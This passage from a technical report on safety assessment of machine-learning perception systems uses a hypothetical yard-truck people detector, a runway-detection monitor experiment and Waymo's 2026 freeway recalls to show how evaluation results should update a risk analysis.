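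Results by subgroup can reveal a high error rate that the overall average obscures. Suppose the supplier tests the detector on 2,000 people and it misses 40, or 2 per cent. If 50 of the 2,000 wore reflective rain capes and the detector missed 20 of those, the miss rate is 40 per cent for people in capes and about 1 per cent for everybody else. If nobody in the test had worn a cape, the overall rate would have been lower and the supplier would not have found the weakness. Similarly, in the earlier example of the nine-year-old's chest scan, a supplier that leaves children out of its study would have no poor results for them to report.

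How the supplier divides its data also affects the result. Hodge and colleagues note that developers often assume training, test and operating data all come from the same distribution. If the yard supplier pools images from ten yards and sets aside a random tenth for testing, every test image shows a yard that is also in the training data, so the score indicates little about how the model will perform at an eleventh yard. Dario and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting their data by runway, because images of the same runway are too similar, and testing on 79 runways absent from the training data. A supplier that sells to new sites can do the equivalent by reserving all the images from some yards for testing.

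According to Hussain and colleagues, the LNE standard requires, besides subgroup results and sensor-fault tests, tests with different user profiles and a protocol that detects whether the model has learned its training data too closely or not closely enough. Results from repeated tests must vary only within limits set during design, and the supplier must tell the client about any cases it cannot reproduce. This disclosure is useful because if the detector misses a person on one run and finds the same person on the next, the supplier has probably found a case near the threshold, where small differences decide the outcome.

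Trials in real conditions then check the test environment. Suppose the detector misses 2 per cent of people at 20 lux in a simulated yard and 3.5 per cent in a real one, and the supplier had allowed a difference of one percentage point. The detector fails the trial, and all the simulated figures become doubtful, including those for conditions too dangerous to reproduce with real people. The runway error rates likewise may not hold for a camera on an aircraft, because Dario and colleagues tested the model only on synthetic images. They did so because it had learned only from synthetic images.

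LNE requires suppliers to give their clients a list of behaviour observed outside the domain. An entry for the yard detector could read "10 lux, dry, 400 people, 120 missed, no warning given". Because the list covers only observed behaviour, suppliers have an incentive to test less outside the domain, and one that never tests below 20 lux has little to list. The required stress tests limit this problem somewhat, but they leave open how far past the boundary a supplier has to test, and an auditor could reasonably ask how the supplier chose its last test point.

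### How a monitor works

A monitor computes a value from the current conditions, the input or the model's internal state, and triggers a fallback if that value is beyond a limit. On the yard truck, for example, a light sensor triggers a stop below 20 lux. This monitor is reliable as long as the sensor's reading matches the light where people are, but the two may differ behind a parked trailer.

When no sensor measures a condition directly, the monitor has to rely on indirect signs, and the supplier must decide how strict to make its limit. A stricter limit causes more false alarms but misses fewer of the moments when the truck has left its domain.

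| Setting | Hours outside the domain caught | Hours outside missed | Hours of false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 90%, false alarm 2% of the time | 9 | 1 | about 20 |
| Strict: catches 99%, false alarm 10% of the time | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99 |

Under the lenient setting, false alarms already cause two thirds of the stopped hours, because the truck is nearly always inside its domain. The strict setting would add 54 minutes of protection a year and stop the truck for another 79 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm could happen in an unprotected hour, and on whether the yard's staff would tolerate the extra stops or find a way to switch the monitor off.

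### The landing experiment

Dario and colleagues measured this trade-off for three kinds of monitor on the same task, a rare direct comparison. They tuned a small image-detection model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others, each showing one runway. They counted a detection as correct only if the area shared by the model's box and the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two boxes covered. By that strict measure, the model got 20.2 per cent of the images wrong.

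The monitors worked as follows.

- The domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach limits and rejected anything outside them.
- The input monitor computed four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme by the standard of the training images.
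- The model monitor looked at numbers in the last layer of the network. During training, the experimenters collected these numbers for correct detections, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of each group. A new detection outside all the ranges led to a rejection.

The paper reports the results as shares of all images. Recalculating them as shares of the errors makes it easier to see how much each monitor contributed.

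| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of the model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 20.5% | 23% |
| Input | 19.1% | 20% |
| Model | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors. On clean images, the domain and input monitors did barely better than that. Only the model monitor was clearly more selective, catching nearly twice as many errors as chance would. The combined gain from the three monitors is nearly the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that the monitors complement each other. They may be right, but this is weak evidence, because the same would be true of three monitors that rejected images at random.

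The domain monitor is meant to catch problems such as an approach at the wrong angle, which matter whether or not the model finds the runway. It is not meant to predict the model's errors. The experimenters also deliberately chose a simple input monitor to illustrate the principle, so better ones exist. With all three monitors running, the system discarded 31 per cent of all images even though the model had handled them correctly, and it still missed half the errors. The experimenters conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

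### Why a monitor can miss a new kind of shift

A second experiment used test images degraded in five ways, with three levels of severity for each. The domain in this study excludes fog, but the domain monitor could not have rejected any image for being foggy, because the image records contain position and attitude but no weather. A domain condition can be enforced during operation only if something measures it.

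The input monitor's results varied enormously with the kind of degradation.

| Test images | Model wrong | Images rejected by input monitor | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Fog, light | 24% | 40% | 37% |
| Fog, heavy | 29% | 95% | 96% |
| Speckle, light | 32% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Speckle, heavy | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Frosted blur, light | 27% | 20% | 19% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% | 16% |
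| Frosted blur, heavy | 41% | 72% | 70% |

For speckle, the monitor caught every error by rejecting practically every image, which makes the system unavailable whenever the camera is slightly noisy. In heavy fog, it rejected 95 per cent of images although the model was still right on 71 per cent. Dario and colleagues consider such rejection rates acceptable because these degradations are rare. That seems fair for an aircraft expected to fly in clear weather, though such rates would not suit a yard that is often foggy.

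Frosted blur, the effect of looking through frosted glass, is the more worrying case. At medium severity, the model's error rate nearly doubled, but the monitor rejected 19 per cent of images, the same share as for undistorted images. This is probably because the blur smears fine detail without greatly changing the four properties the monitor checked: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges.

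Good results on known shifts are therefore weak evidence about new ones. If the experimenters had tested only brightness, speckle and ordinary defocus, the monitor would have appeared to catch nearly everything beyond the mildest levels. When a supplier chooses the monitored properties with certain faults in mind and sets the limits on examples of those faults, testing on the same faults measures how well it prepared for them. A fairer test holds back some kinds of degradation until the monitor is complete. This gives a better estimate of how the monitor handles unexpected degradation, although the test can still include only kinds that somebody thought of.

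Monitors that look inside the model have the same problem. Under heavy speckle, the model monitor caught only 6 per cent of the errors, against 20 per cent on clean images. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the model, so whatever disturbs the model also affects the monitor. There may be a simpler cause as well. This monitor examines detections, so it has nothing to examine when the model finds no runway. If that is what happened, the same design on the yard truck would be weakest at catching missed people, the error that matters most there.

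Other designs check for disagreement between several models, or for objects that appear and vanish from one image to the next. A person detected in images 1 to 10, missed in 11 to 13 and detected again in 14 was presumably there all along. These checks can also miss errors. Several models trained on the same images can all mistake the rain cape for a trailer, and comparing detections between images doesn't reveal a person the detector never finds.

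### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had to recall its vehicles repeatedly in 2026 over problems with freeway lanes closed for construction. In the United States, manufacturers file a report on each recall with the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, which publishes it. The account of causes in these reports is the manufacturer's own.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and reports that they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, summarises the filings for the two recalls that followed in November. Each recall covers 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped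 for police hand signals. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds the date of a software update that came between two groups of incidents in October and November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix in which cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned work zones | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved its cars' awareness of closures and response to them |
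| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | New limits, then a recall; new software from 16 June; freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events | Software update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | California ban from 11 November, nationwide pause on freeways, new recall |

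The closed lane was presumably outside the operational domain, since nobody designs a robotaxi to drive among road workers and their machines. But the cars reached it from an open freeway, past signs and cones, and Waymo's service included freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Roadworks are an ordinary part of freeway driving, and the system has to recognise where the permitted road ends while it is still on that road. The system therefore failed inside the domain, by not recognising that it was about to leave it.

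The recall report attributes the May events to the system failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The choice of remedy depends on which cause applied. A better monitor for unfamiliar scenes might help with the first. With the second, the system may have recognised the cones and steered between them anyway because it gave higher priority to something else on the road, and no check on the camera images would have raised an alarm. As in the corner of the rain-and-darkness table, two conditions that the system could perhaps handle separately led to a failure together.

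Two other Waymo recalls also involve cars that reacted to a condition and then mishandled it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Work on behaviour beyond the limits tends to concentrate on whether the system detects that something is unusual. In these cases it detected enough to react, so a test that scored only detection would have missed the failure.

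Police hand signals are the clearest case of a condition inside the domain. Robotaxis do most of their work at city junctions, where officers direct traffic after accidents and during events. These situations are rare in the data, and they reverse the meaning of a very common signal, because a green light no longer means go when an officer holds up a hand. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November, according to Rivers.

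The recurrence on freeways is hard to interpret because the accounts don't give the number of closed lanes Waymo's cars passed correctly or the freeway miles they drove, so there is no failure rate to compare before and after the June software. The accounts include no events between 25 June and 1 October. The fix may have worked for a while, or the review that found the eight events may have started in October. The company reports no collisions or injuries in the eleven events of October and November, but that depended partly on whether anyone was standing in the lane, just as the detector that misses people causes no injuries when they step aside in time.

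The June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. Whatever tests Waymo ran before returning to freeways did not reveal that its cars would still enter closed lanes in the autumn. A table of hazards lists "closed lane" as one entry, but on the road a closure can be marked by a sign at a ramp, a row of cones beside the next lane or a police car across the carriageway. A supplier that fixes one of these forms gains evidence about that form, but not necessarily about the others. The stated aim of the 6 November update was to keep cars away from closures, but three days later three cars drove into one. If the update relied on knowing about closures in advance, it would not work for a closure missing from the data, though it is unclear from the published accounts whether that happened.

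The events also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Every car of a generation runs much the same software, so a layout of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. When a human driver misreads the cones, other drivers usually do not make the same mistake. In the analysis, seven entries on one day may therefore reflect a single weakness at a single site, and a fleet can go months without trouble and then fail many times in an afternoon.

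Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That can be true even if the cars perform poorly in one rare subgroup of driving, just as an overall miss rate of 2 per cent concealed a miss rate of 40 per cent for people in rain capes. The California motor vehicle department focused on such a subgroup when it called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

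Waymo is dealing with closed lanes for now by keeping its cars off freeways altogether. It did something similar about floods in April, when, according to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure. Both measures shrink the domain to one whose boundary the system can check reliably. A car may fail to recognise a row of cones at night, but it can tell from a map whether a road is a freeway. However, passengers also lose the freeway journeys on which no lane would have been closed.

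## How evaluation results change the risk analysis

Before training the yard detector, the supplier assumed that it would miss one person in every 10,000 encounters, in any light and any weather. An encounter means that someone is in the truck's path or about to step into it, and a miss means that the detector does not report that person in time for the truck to brake. In evaluation, the miss rate varied a thousandfold between conditions. The supplier now has to add those rates and any other test findings to the risk analysis, and decide what to change before selling the detector.

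### Comparing assumed with observed behaviour

The supplier writes the test result beside each assumption in the preliminary analysis. Some assumptions hold and others fail. For many, the tests are inconclusive, and the supplier may be tempted to keep the old figure as if the tests had confirmed it.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, treat an inconclusive test result as a separate outcome. They studied models that detect cars in LiDAR data, which record distances measured with laser pulses. To keep the average share of wrong detections among those accepted within a target, the system rejected detections whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and used it unchanged in another, such as rain. They then tested whether the data from the second condition showed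 that the system met the target, showed that it missed the target, or were inconclusive. When they counted every frame as separate evidence, 168 of 240 tests gave a definite answer. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, and when they counted whole recordings instead, only 5 tests did. For the yard detector, too, many lines may need the entry "not determined", followed by either more tests or a more pessimistic assumption.

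A general quality score is a poor substitute for the quantity used in the risk analysis, because that quantity can get much worse while the score barely changes. From clear weather to rain, the usual measure of how well the uncertainty value separates right from wrong detections went from 0.844 to 0.856, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9 to 17 per cent. Rain may not have caused the rise, since the rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic.

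The yard supplier has a similar problem because it counts people missed per image in its tests but people missed per encounter in its risk analysis. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how to convert between such measures for a stop-sign detector. The analysis starts from a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. A car receives many frames of each sign as it approaches, so one bad frame need not matter. The detector is therefore required to detect signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames.

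How much the extra frames help depends on whether the errors are independent. On a dry night at 20 lux, the yard detector missed 2 per cent of people. If its errors in successive images were independent, the probability of missing a person in three images in a row would be 0.02³, or 0.000008. But a person missed because of dark overalls may be missed again in the next image, because the overalls are still dark. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, make the same distinction for cars: errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, while those caused by a reflective surface keep recurring. The supplier therefore measures whole encounters and finds a miss rate of 0.002 near the limits of the domain, 250 times the figure that independence would give.

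### Adding hazards and foreseeable use outside the domain

Testing also turns up hazards missing from the preliminary analysis, such as the worker in a reflective rain cape or the camera that freezes on a picture of an empty yard. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing has broken, sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a simulated layout that makes a robot breach its safety limits moves through these categories. The failure reveals an unknown hazardous scenario, which becomes a known hazardous one, and engineers then look for measures that will make it a known safe one. Adding the rain cape to the table raises the recorded risk without making anyone in the yard safer, so a final analysis may look worse than the preliminary one simply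 because the testing was better.

The supplier has to decide how finely to divide the new entries. *When and How Severely* (2026), which tested a driving model under sensor noise, argues against a single entry for "sensor noise". One noise limit for all six driving scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of them. Two disturbances that pushed the planned path off course by the same average amount could also differ in how often they caused severe errors. In the yard, "poor light" probably needs separate entries for a person standing beside a dark trailer and one walking out from behind it. But each division leaves fewer test cases per entry, so the supplier should divide only where the failure rate, the severity or the remedy is likely to differ.

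Use outside the operational domain belongs in the table as well. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that the search for hazards under ISO 21448 is explicitly not limited to that domain. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE; Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a system ends up outside it. Conditions can change without warning, or the system can detect the boundary too late. The boundary can also be ambiguous. For example, a farm robot designed for rain but not for snow has no clear limit when rain turns to sleet. Sometimes the system detects the boundary but has nobody to hand control to, and carrying on is the safest thing it can do.

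In the yard, a lamp might fail mid-shift, or the truck's light sensor might not register a dark spot behind a trailer. A manager might also tape over the sensor because a ship is waiting. The CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18228, counts both intentional and unintentional acts as reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the analysis should cover the taped sensor as well as the lamp failure that nobody noticed. The list can't be complete because analysts can examine only those conditions outside the domain that they can imagine, and Hawkins and colleagues accept approximations here for that reason.

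### Estimating exposure and replacing the miss rates

The supplier now sorts all encounters into three zones. The edge covers light from 20 to 40 lux and rain from 5 to 10 millimetres an hour. Better conditions belong to the core, and anything beyond the stated limits is outside. Each zone needs three figures: its share of all encounters (w), the detector's miss rate there (m), and the share of misses that a monitor catches with a safe stop (d). The sum runs over the zones:

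misses per encounter = Σ w × m × (1 − d)

| Zone | w | m | d | w × m × (1 − d) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.94 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.000094 | 24% |
| Edge | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.000100 | 25% |
| Outside | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.000200 | 51% |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.000394 | 100% |

The original assumed miss rate of 0.0001 was right for the core, where 94 per cent of encounters take place, but the overall rate is nearly four times as high. The outside zone has 1 per cent of encounters but about half of the misses, even with a monitor that catches four out of five.

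Suppose a truck has two encounters an hour and a miss injures someone 5 per cent of the time. The preliminary analysis assumed a miss rate of 0.0001 per encounter, which gave 2 × 0.0001 × 0.05, or 0.00001 injuries an hour. The evaluation results raise the estimate to about 0.000039, or one injury in roughly 25,000 hours instead of one in 100,000. For a fleet of 100 trucks that each run 2,000 hours a year, the estimate rises from two injuries a year to about eight.

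Salay and colleagues published a more elaborate version of this calculation for driverless cars. For each kind of dangerous situation, they multiply how often it occurs, how often the perception system errs in it and how often that error leads to a crash. They split the error rate by conditions such as weather and lighting, and weight each condition by its share. Their conditions, like the yard's zones, must not overlap, or the sum would count some cases twice.

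They also include a separate term for crashes that fit none of the listed patterns. They suggest 0.6 per cent as an example, because an American classification of the situations that precede crashes covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. The yard formula has no such term, so it covers only the kinds of encounter that were tested. The supplier could add an allowance for the rest, but would have little to base the number on unless someone has classified yard accidents in the same way.

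Each zone's share w is its share of encounters, not of hours. If shifts change at dusk, when many people are on foot, the edge zone might have 2 per cent of the hours but 5 per cent of the encounters. The supplier can estimate the shares from light logs, weather records and site visits. It can't take them from the test set, because testers deliberately collect difficult cases. Giving the three zones equal weight would overestimate the misses per encounter at 0.0074, about 19 times the figure in the table. The shares also differ between customers. In a badly lit yard with 5 per cent of encounters outside the domain and 90 per cent in the core, the total rises to about 0.0012, three times the figure in the table. A supplier with many customers should therefore calculate a range, or at least the result for the worst yard it expects to serve.

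**Miss rates.** Each m must come from tests in its own zone, and it carries statistical uncertainty, which is largest where tests are few.

The supplier must calculate the monitor's d from the encounters in which the detector misses someone, not from all encounters in the zone. Suppose the detector misses someone in 100 of 1,000 encounters outside the domain, and the monitor stops the truck in 800 of the 1,000. If those 800 include 80 of the misses, d is 0.8. If they include only 50, because the monitor and the detector tend to fail in the same conditions, d is 0.5 and the total rises from 0.000394 to 0.000694. Stops that come too late don't count, so a monitor that recognises nine excursions in ten can still have a d of 0.8.

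**Harm per miss.** The estimate that 5 per cent of misses cause harm also needs a basis. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) makes a comparable estimate for cars. It multiplies the share of driving in each of three speed ranges by the probability of a potentially dangerous situation at that speed, and adds the products: 0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 ≈ 0.199. On these figures, about one severe perception error in five can lead to a failure of the whole vehicle, though such a failure need not hurt anyone. Salay and colleagues assume in their case study that every dangerous error ends in a crash, so they need no such estimate. On that assumption, the yard figure would be 20 times as high, at 0.00079 an hour.

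The probability that a miss causes harm may also differ between zones. People who can't see well in the dark may be slower to step out of the way. If a miss injures someone 10 per cent of the time outside the domain and 5 per cent of the time elsewhere, the estimate rises from 0.000039 to 0.000059 injuries an hour, even though the detector hasn't changed.

### Choosing measures

Suppose the supplier had decided before testing that it would accept at most 0.00002 injuries an hour. The estimate is about twice that, so the supplier has to change something. The table applies the formula to some of the options.

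| Measure | Assumed effect | Misses per encounter | Injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.000394 | 0.000039 |
| Retrain on more dark and wet images | Edge miss rate falls from 0.002 to 0.001 | 0.000344 | 0.000034 |
| Require brighter lamps as a condition of use | Half of the outside encounters move to the edge | 0.000304 | 0.000030 |
| Improve the monitor | d outside rises from 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.000244 | 0.000024 |
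| Retrain and improve the monitor | Both effects | 0.000194 | 0.000019 |
| All three | All effects | 0.000174 | 0.000017 |

No single measure brings the estimate below the limit. Retraining and a better monitor together bring it just below. Adding the lamps as well helps much less than adding them alone would, because the monitor has already removed most of the risk from the encounters they would brighten. More than half of the remaining misses now occur in the core, so further work on the edge would reduce the risk only slightly.

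A condition of use is usually the cheapest measure for the supplier, since the customer pays for the lamps. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, puts such measures last. Manufacturers must first try to make the design itself safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then turn to safety information and training. The reason for this order also applies to trucks: a condition of use reduces risk only as far as customers comply with it, and the supplier has little control over that.

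Retraining can change the miss rate in every zone, a drawback the table leaves out. Suppose it halves the edge rate as planned but raises the core rate from 0.0001 to 0.00016. The change at the edge lowers the overall miss rate by 0.00005, but the change in the core raises it by 0.000056 because so many encounters take place there, leaving the detector slightly worse overall. The supplier therefore has to repeat the tests in all zones, but it can usually keep the rest of the analysis. Salay and colleagues designed their version so that a retrained model requires new error rates, while the list of situations and in most cases the exposure figures stay the same. The exposure figures might change if the vehicle avoids conditions its old model handled badly, because it might enter them again with a better model.

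### Checking the measures for new hazards

A monitor that stops the truck can itself cause accidents. The automatic emergency braking example in ISO 21448, which Betschinske and colleagues analyse, treats unintended braking as a hazard because a following vehicle may hit the car. Without the yard monitor, the outside zone would contribute 0.001 misses per encounter instead of 0.0002, so the monitor prevents about 0.00008 injuries an hour. If it stops the truck 20 times in 1,000 hours, it causes more injuries than it prevents if more than one stop in 250 injures somebody. That seems unlikely at walking pace in an open yard, but much more likely on a busy ramp in the rain.

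Rejecting uncertain detections can do more direct damage, because correct detections are rejected too. In Patel and Jung's frame-by-frame tests, thresholds chosen in one condition sometimes kept wrong detections below 1 per cent in another, but let through at most 29 per cent of the correct ones. The vehicle's planning software would never have received the rest, which were real cars, yet a supplier that looked only at false alarms would have recorded the result as a success.

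Handing control to a person also takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver may need around 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily after taking over. At 10 kilometres an hour, a truck covers nearly 100 metres in that time. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention, and they lose the skills they would need in an emergency. The supplier therefore cannot claim a high d for operator takeover without testing it.

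Suppliers usually judge such side effects by their net result. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the principles that developers use with ISO 21448, under which the overall safety benefit must outweigh any new risk. This is reasonable, but a net benefit can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. For example, an emergency stop protects a pedestrian but endangers the driver behind. The supplier should record both effects separately before subtracting one from the other, especially since neither person has a say in the decision.

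### Narrowing the domain on paper

The table of measures leaves out the option of narrowing the operational domain. The supplier could raise the minimum light level from 20 to 40 lux and lower the maximum rainfall from 10 to 5 millimetres an hour, so that the whole edge zone falls outside the domain.

Evaluation results can give good evidence for changing the limits of a system's operational domain. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derive the first limits of a parking system's domain from a hazard analysis. They then simulate the car within those limits, where it can still fail, and use the results to redraw the limits with a decision tree, a model that learns if-then rules. A person needs to check the rules because they can contradict each other. In the paper's example, one rule places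 a car driving at 60 kilometres an hour in moderate rain outside the domain, and another places it inside.

But narrowing the domain has the same problem as drawing it closely around the data, because the figures can improve without making anyone safer. The new limits reduce the miss rate inside the domain from about 0.000196 to 0.0001, and the supplier could claim that its original assumption was correct, even though the total would still be 0.000394 misses per encounter.

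A supplier can reply that it shouldn't promise a domain that its tests don't support. Osborne and Hawkins argue in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that nobody can demonstrate a system's safety except in a defined context. Customers who know that the detector is reliable only above 40 lux can install better lamps, buy a different product or keep people out of the yard after dark. They will probably do none of these if they rely on a false limit of 20 lux.

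Each side is right in some cases, and the supplier can tell which by keeping the old zones and recalculating the total for the same encounters. If only the wording of the manual has changed, w, m and d stay the same, and so does the total. If the supplier also makes the monitor stop the truck at the new limits, and it catches 80 per cent of misses in the former edge zone, the total falls to 0.000314. By this test, Waymo's withdrawal from freeways also reduces risk, because its cars no longer encounter closed freeway lanes.

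Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in winds below 15 kilometres an hour with gusts up to 20, but treats 12 as its limit to allow for inaccurate and delayed readings. This is almost the reverse of narrowing the domain on paper, because the drone's behaviour changes while the stated domain stays the same. Where a supplier has a choice, adding this kind of margin is better than rewording the manual.

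The former edge zone must in any case stay in the risk analysis, because a supplier can't assume people will deal with whatever happens beyond the new limit. Osborne and Hawkins point out that designers of autonomous systems cannot necessarily rely on a human to react safely to unexpected events, as traditional systems do.

### Recording the result and signing it

A useful record shows how each figure was obtained. For the yard detector, one line might give the hazard (a person beside a dark trailer at 20 to 40 lux), the assumed miss rate (0.0001) and the observed miss rate (0.002). It would also identify the model version, the test and its number of encounters, the source of the exposure estimate, the measure chosen and the result of the repeat test. The old assumption should stay visible, because a supplier that was wrong by a factor of 20 at the edge of this domain should be more cautious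 in the preliminary analysis for its next product.

SACE requires developers to log what they did during testing, who did it and when, along with any problems, fixes and decisions. This matters for learned systems because a team can easily test one version and ship another. A signature should therefore cover a specific combination of model, monitor and manual.

The person who signs the final risk analysis needs the authority to delay the sale, which a test engineer often lacks. Hawkins and colleagues observe that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the ones exposed to it. For example, automotive engineers decide for passengers and other road users. The reasons for accepting a risk therefore need to be documented and communicated.

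### How established procedures arrange the update

None of the main procedures uses exactly this sequence. Their differences affect what the supplier has to do after a bad test result.

| Procedure | What follows a bad test result | Operation outside the domain | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, medical devices | More risk control, or a comparison of benefit and risk | Covered as foreseeable misuse | Collect and review information; reassess if needed |
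| ISO 21448, vehicles | Modify the system and restart the process | Included in the search for hazards | Monitor in the field, including the accuracy of the risk estimate |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in vehicles | Report the weakness, and where it occurs, to the developers of the wider system | Limits of the input range reported upwards | Feed weaknesses seen in use back into the data |
| SACE, autonomous systems | Show that measures deal with the hazardous failure | Needs a safety argument of its own | Not covered |
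| prEN 18228, AI under EU law | Risk control, then evaluation of the remaining risk | Foreseeable misuse has its own heading | Collect and review information, then act |

The CEN-CENELEC draft is most similar to ISO 14971 and takes some definitions from it. But it puts testing in a separate clause between risk evaluation and risk control, whereas ISO 14971 treats checks mainly as proof that control measures work. The draft's order suits learned systems, whose risks often emerge only in testing. The draft lacks ISO 14971's separate headings for weighing benefits against risks and for new risks that arise from control measures.

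The draft may have no heading on benefits because it also covers fundamental rights. A manufacturer can argue that a scanner that misses a few tumours is acceptable because it finds many that doctors would overlook, and the patients who run the risk also stand to benefit. But in a recruitment system, faster answers for some applicants can't easily make up for discrimination against others.

ISO 21448 differs from both because it also requires the supplier to provide evidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. ISO 14971 covers known and foreseeable hazards. Betschinske and colleagues mention unscripted real-world driving and long-term fleet tests as sources of this evidence. The yard supplier could similarly run trucks with safety drivers in several unfamiliar yards and count the kinds of failure that are not yet in the table. If new kinds still appear in the tenth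 yard, the analysis is not ready to sign.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system inside a vehicle, so some decisions about risk fall to the people responsible for the whole vehicle. Hawkins' worked example tests a sign detector in artificial haze and finds that it keeps the required precision only up to the middle of the haze scale. The team can then add data, change the design, or propose to the people responsible for the vehicle that it operate only up to a certain level of fog. For the yard detector, the supplier would report the weakness in wet, dark conditions to the truck maker as a specific finding. The truck maker could then add a laser scanner or lower the truck's speed, neither of which the supplier can do. The supplier can estimate how often the detector misses, but it needs the truck maker's figures for speed and braking to estimate injuries.

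SACE covers operation beyond the limits most thoroughly, while most of the other procedures treat it as one more source of hazards. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a separate argument that the system remains safe there. Developers must examine how the system behaves as it approaches and crosses the boundary in both directions, and whether it recognises the boundary too early, too late or by mistake. They also check for rapid switching between "inside" and "outside", which could make a truck stop and start repeatedly at 20 lux. They then define the least risky behaviour outside the domain and test that the system carries it out. The yard supplier would need this evidence to support its claim that d is 0.8. SACE ends before the product goes into service, so a supplier must combine it with another procedure that covers the period afterwards.

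### What should reopen the analysis after release

The injury rate predicted in the table is only one per 25,000 hours, so waiting for injuries would be a poor way to check the estimate. Misses are more frequent, at about 0.8 per 1,000 hours, but the detector's log does not record them. The supplier can find some of them from near-miss reports by yard staff or by comparing the detector's output with a laser scanner's.

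The inputs to the formula are easier to monitor. If people are on foot about as often in good light as in bad, an outside share of 0.01 means that the truck spends about 10 of every 1,000 hours outside the domain. Suppose one yard's light logs show 30 hours instead. With w at 0.03 for the outside zone and 0.92 for the core, the total doubles to about 0.0008 misses per encounter. The supplier can agree in advance to reopen the analysis whenever the share passes a set value, such as 0.015. ISO 21448 calls for this kind of monitoring, since it includes checking the residual-risk estimate made at release.

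Hodge and colleagues expect a safety-critical autonomous system's environment to change throughout its service life, and the change may be hard to notice. Lamps age, trees grow in front of them, and a warehouse that used to close at six starts a night shift. The customer usually knows about the night shift before the supplier does, so the supplier needs to arrange to be told.

The supplier's own changes are easier to identify, though it is harder to say which of them matter. A retrained model or a new camera clearly calls for new miss rates. A software update that lets the truck drive faster does not change the detector, but it makes a miss more likely to injure someone. Hussain and colleagues describe a method that European railways use for such judgements. The company proposing a change considers the worst credible result if the change fails, how novel and complex it is, and whether the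 company could monitor and reverse it. It must also consider recent changes that it judged insignificant at the time. This last criterion suits learned systems well, because small monthly updates can add up to a very different detector even if none of them seemed large enough to reopen the analysis.

Some events should reopen the risk analysis without having to reach a threshold. If a truck fails to detect someone in a wheelchair and the analysis has no entry for wheelchairs, one case is enough, because none of the rates in the table covers it.

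## What residual risk is and how far it can be estimated

With a retrained model and a better monitor, the yard detector's estimated risk falls to about 0.000019 injuries an hour, just under the supplier's limit of 0.00002. This estimate covers only one hazard, the detector missing a person, and relies on fairly few trials in the conditions that matter most.

### One hazard and the whole system

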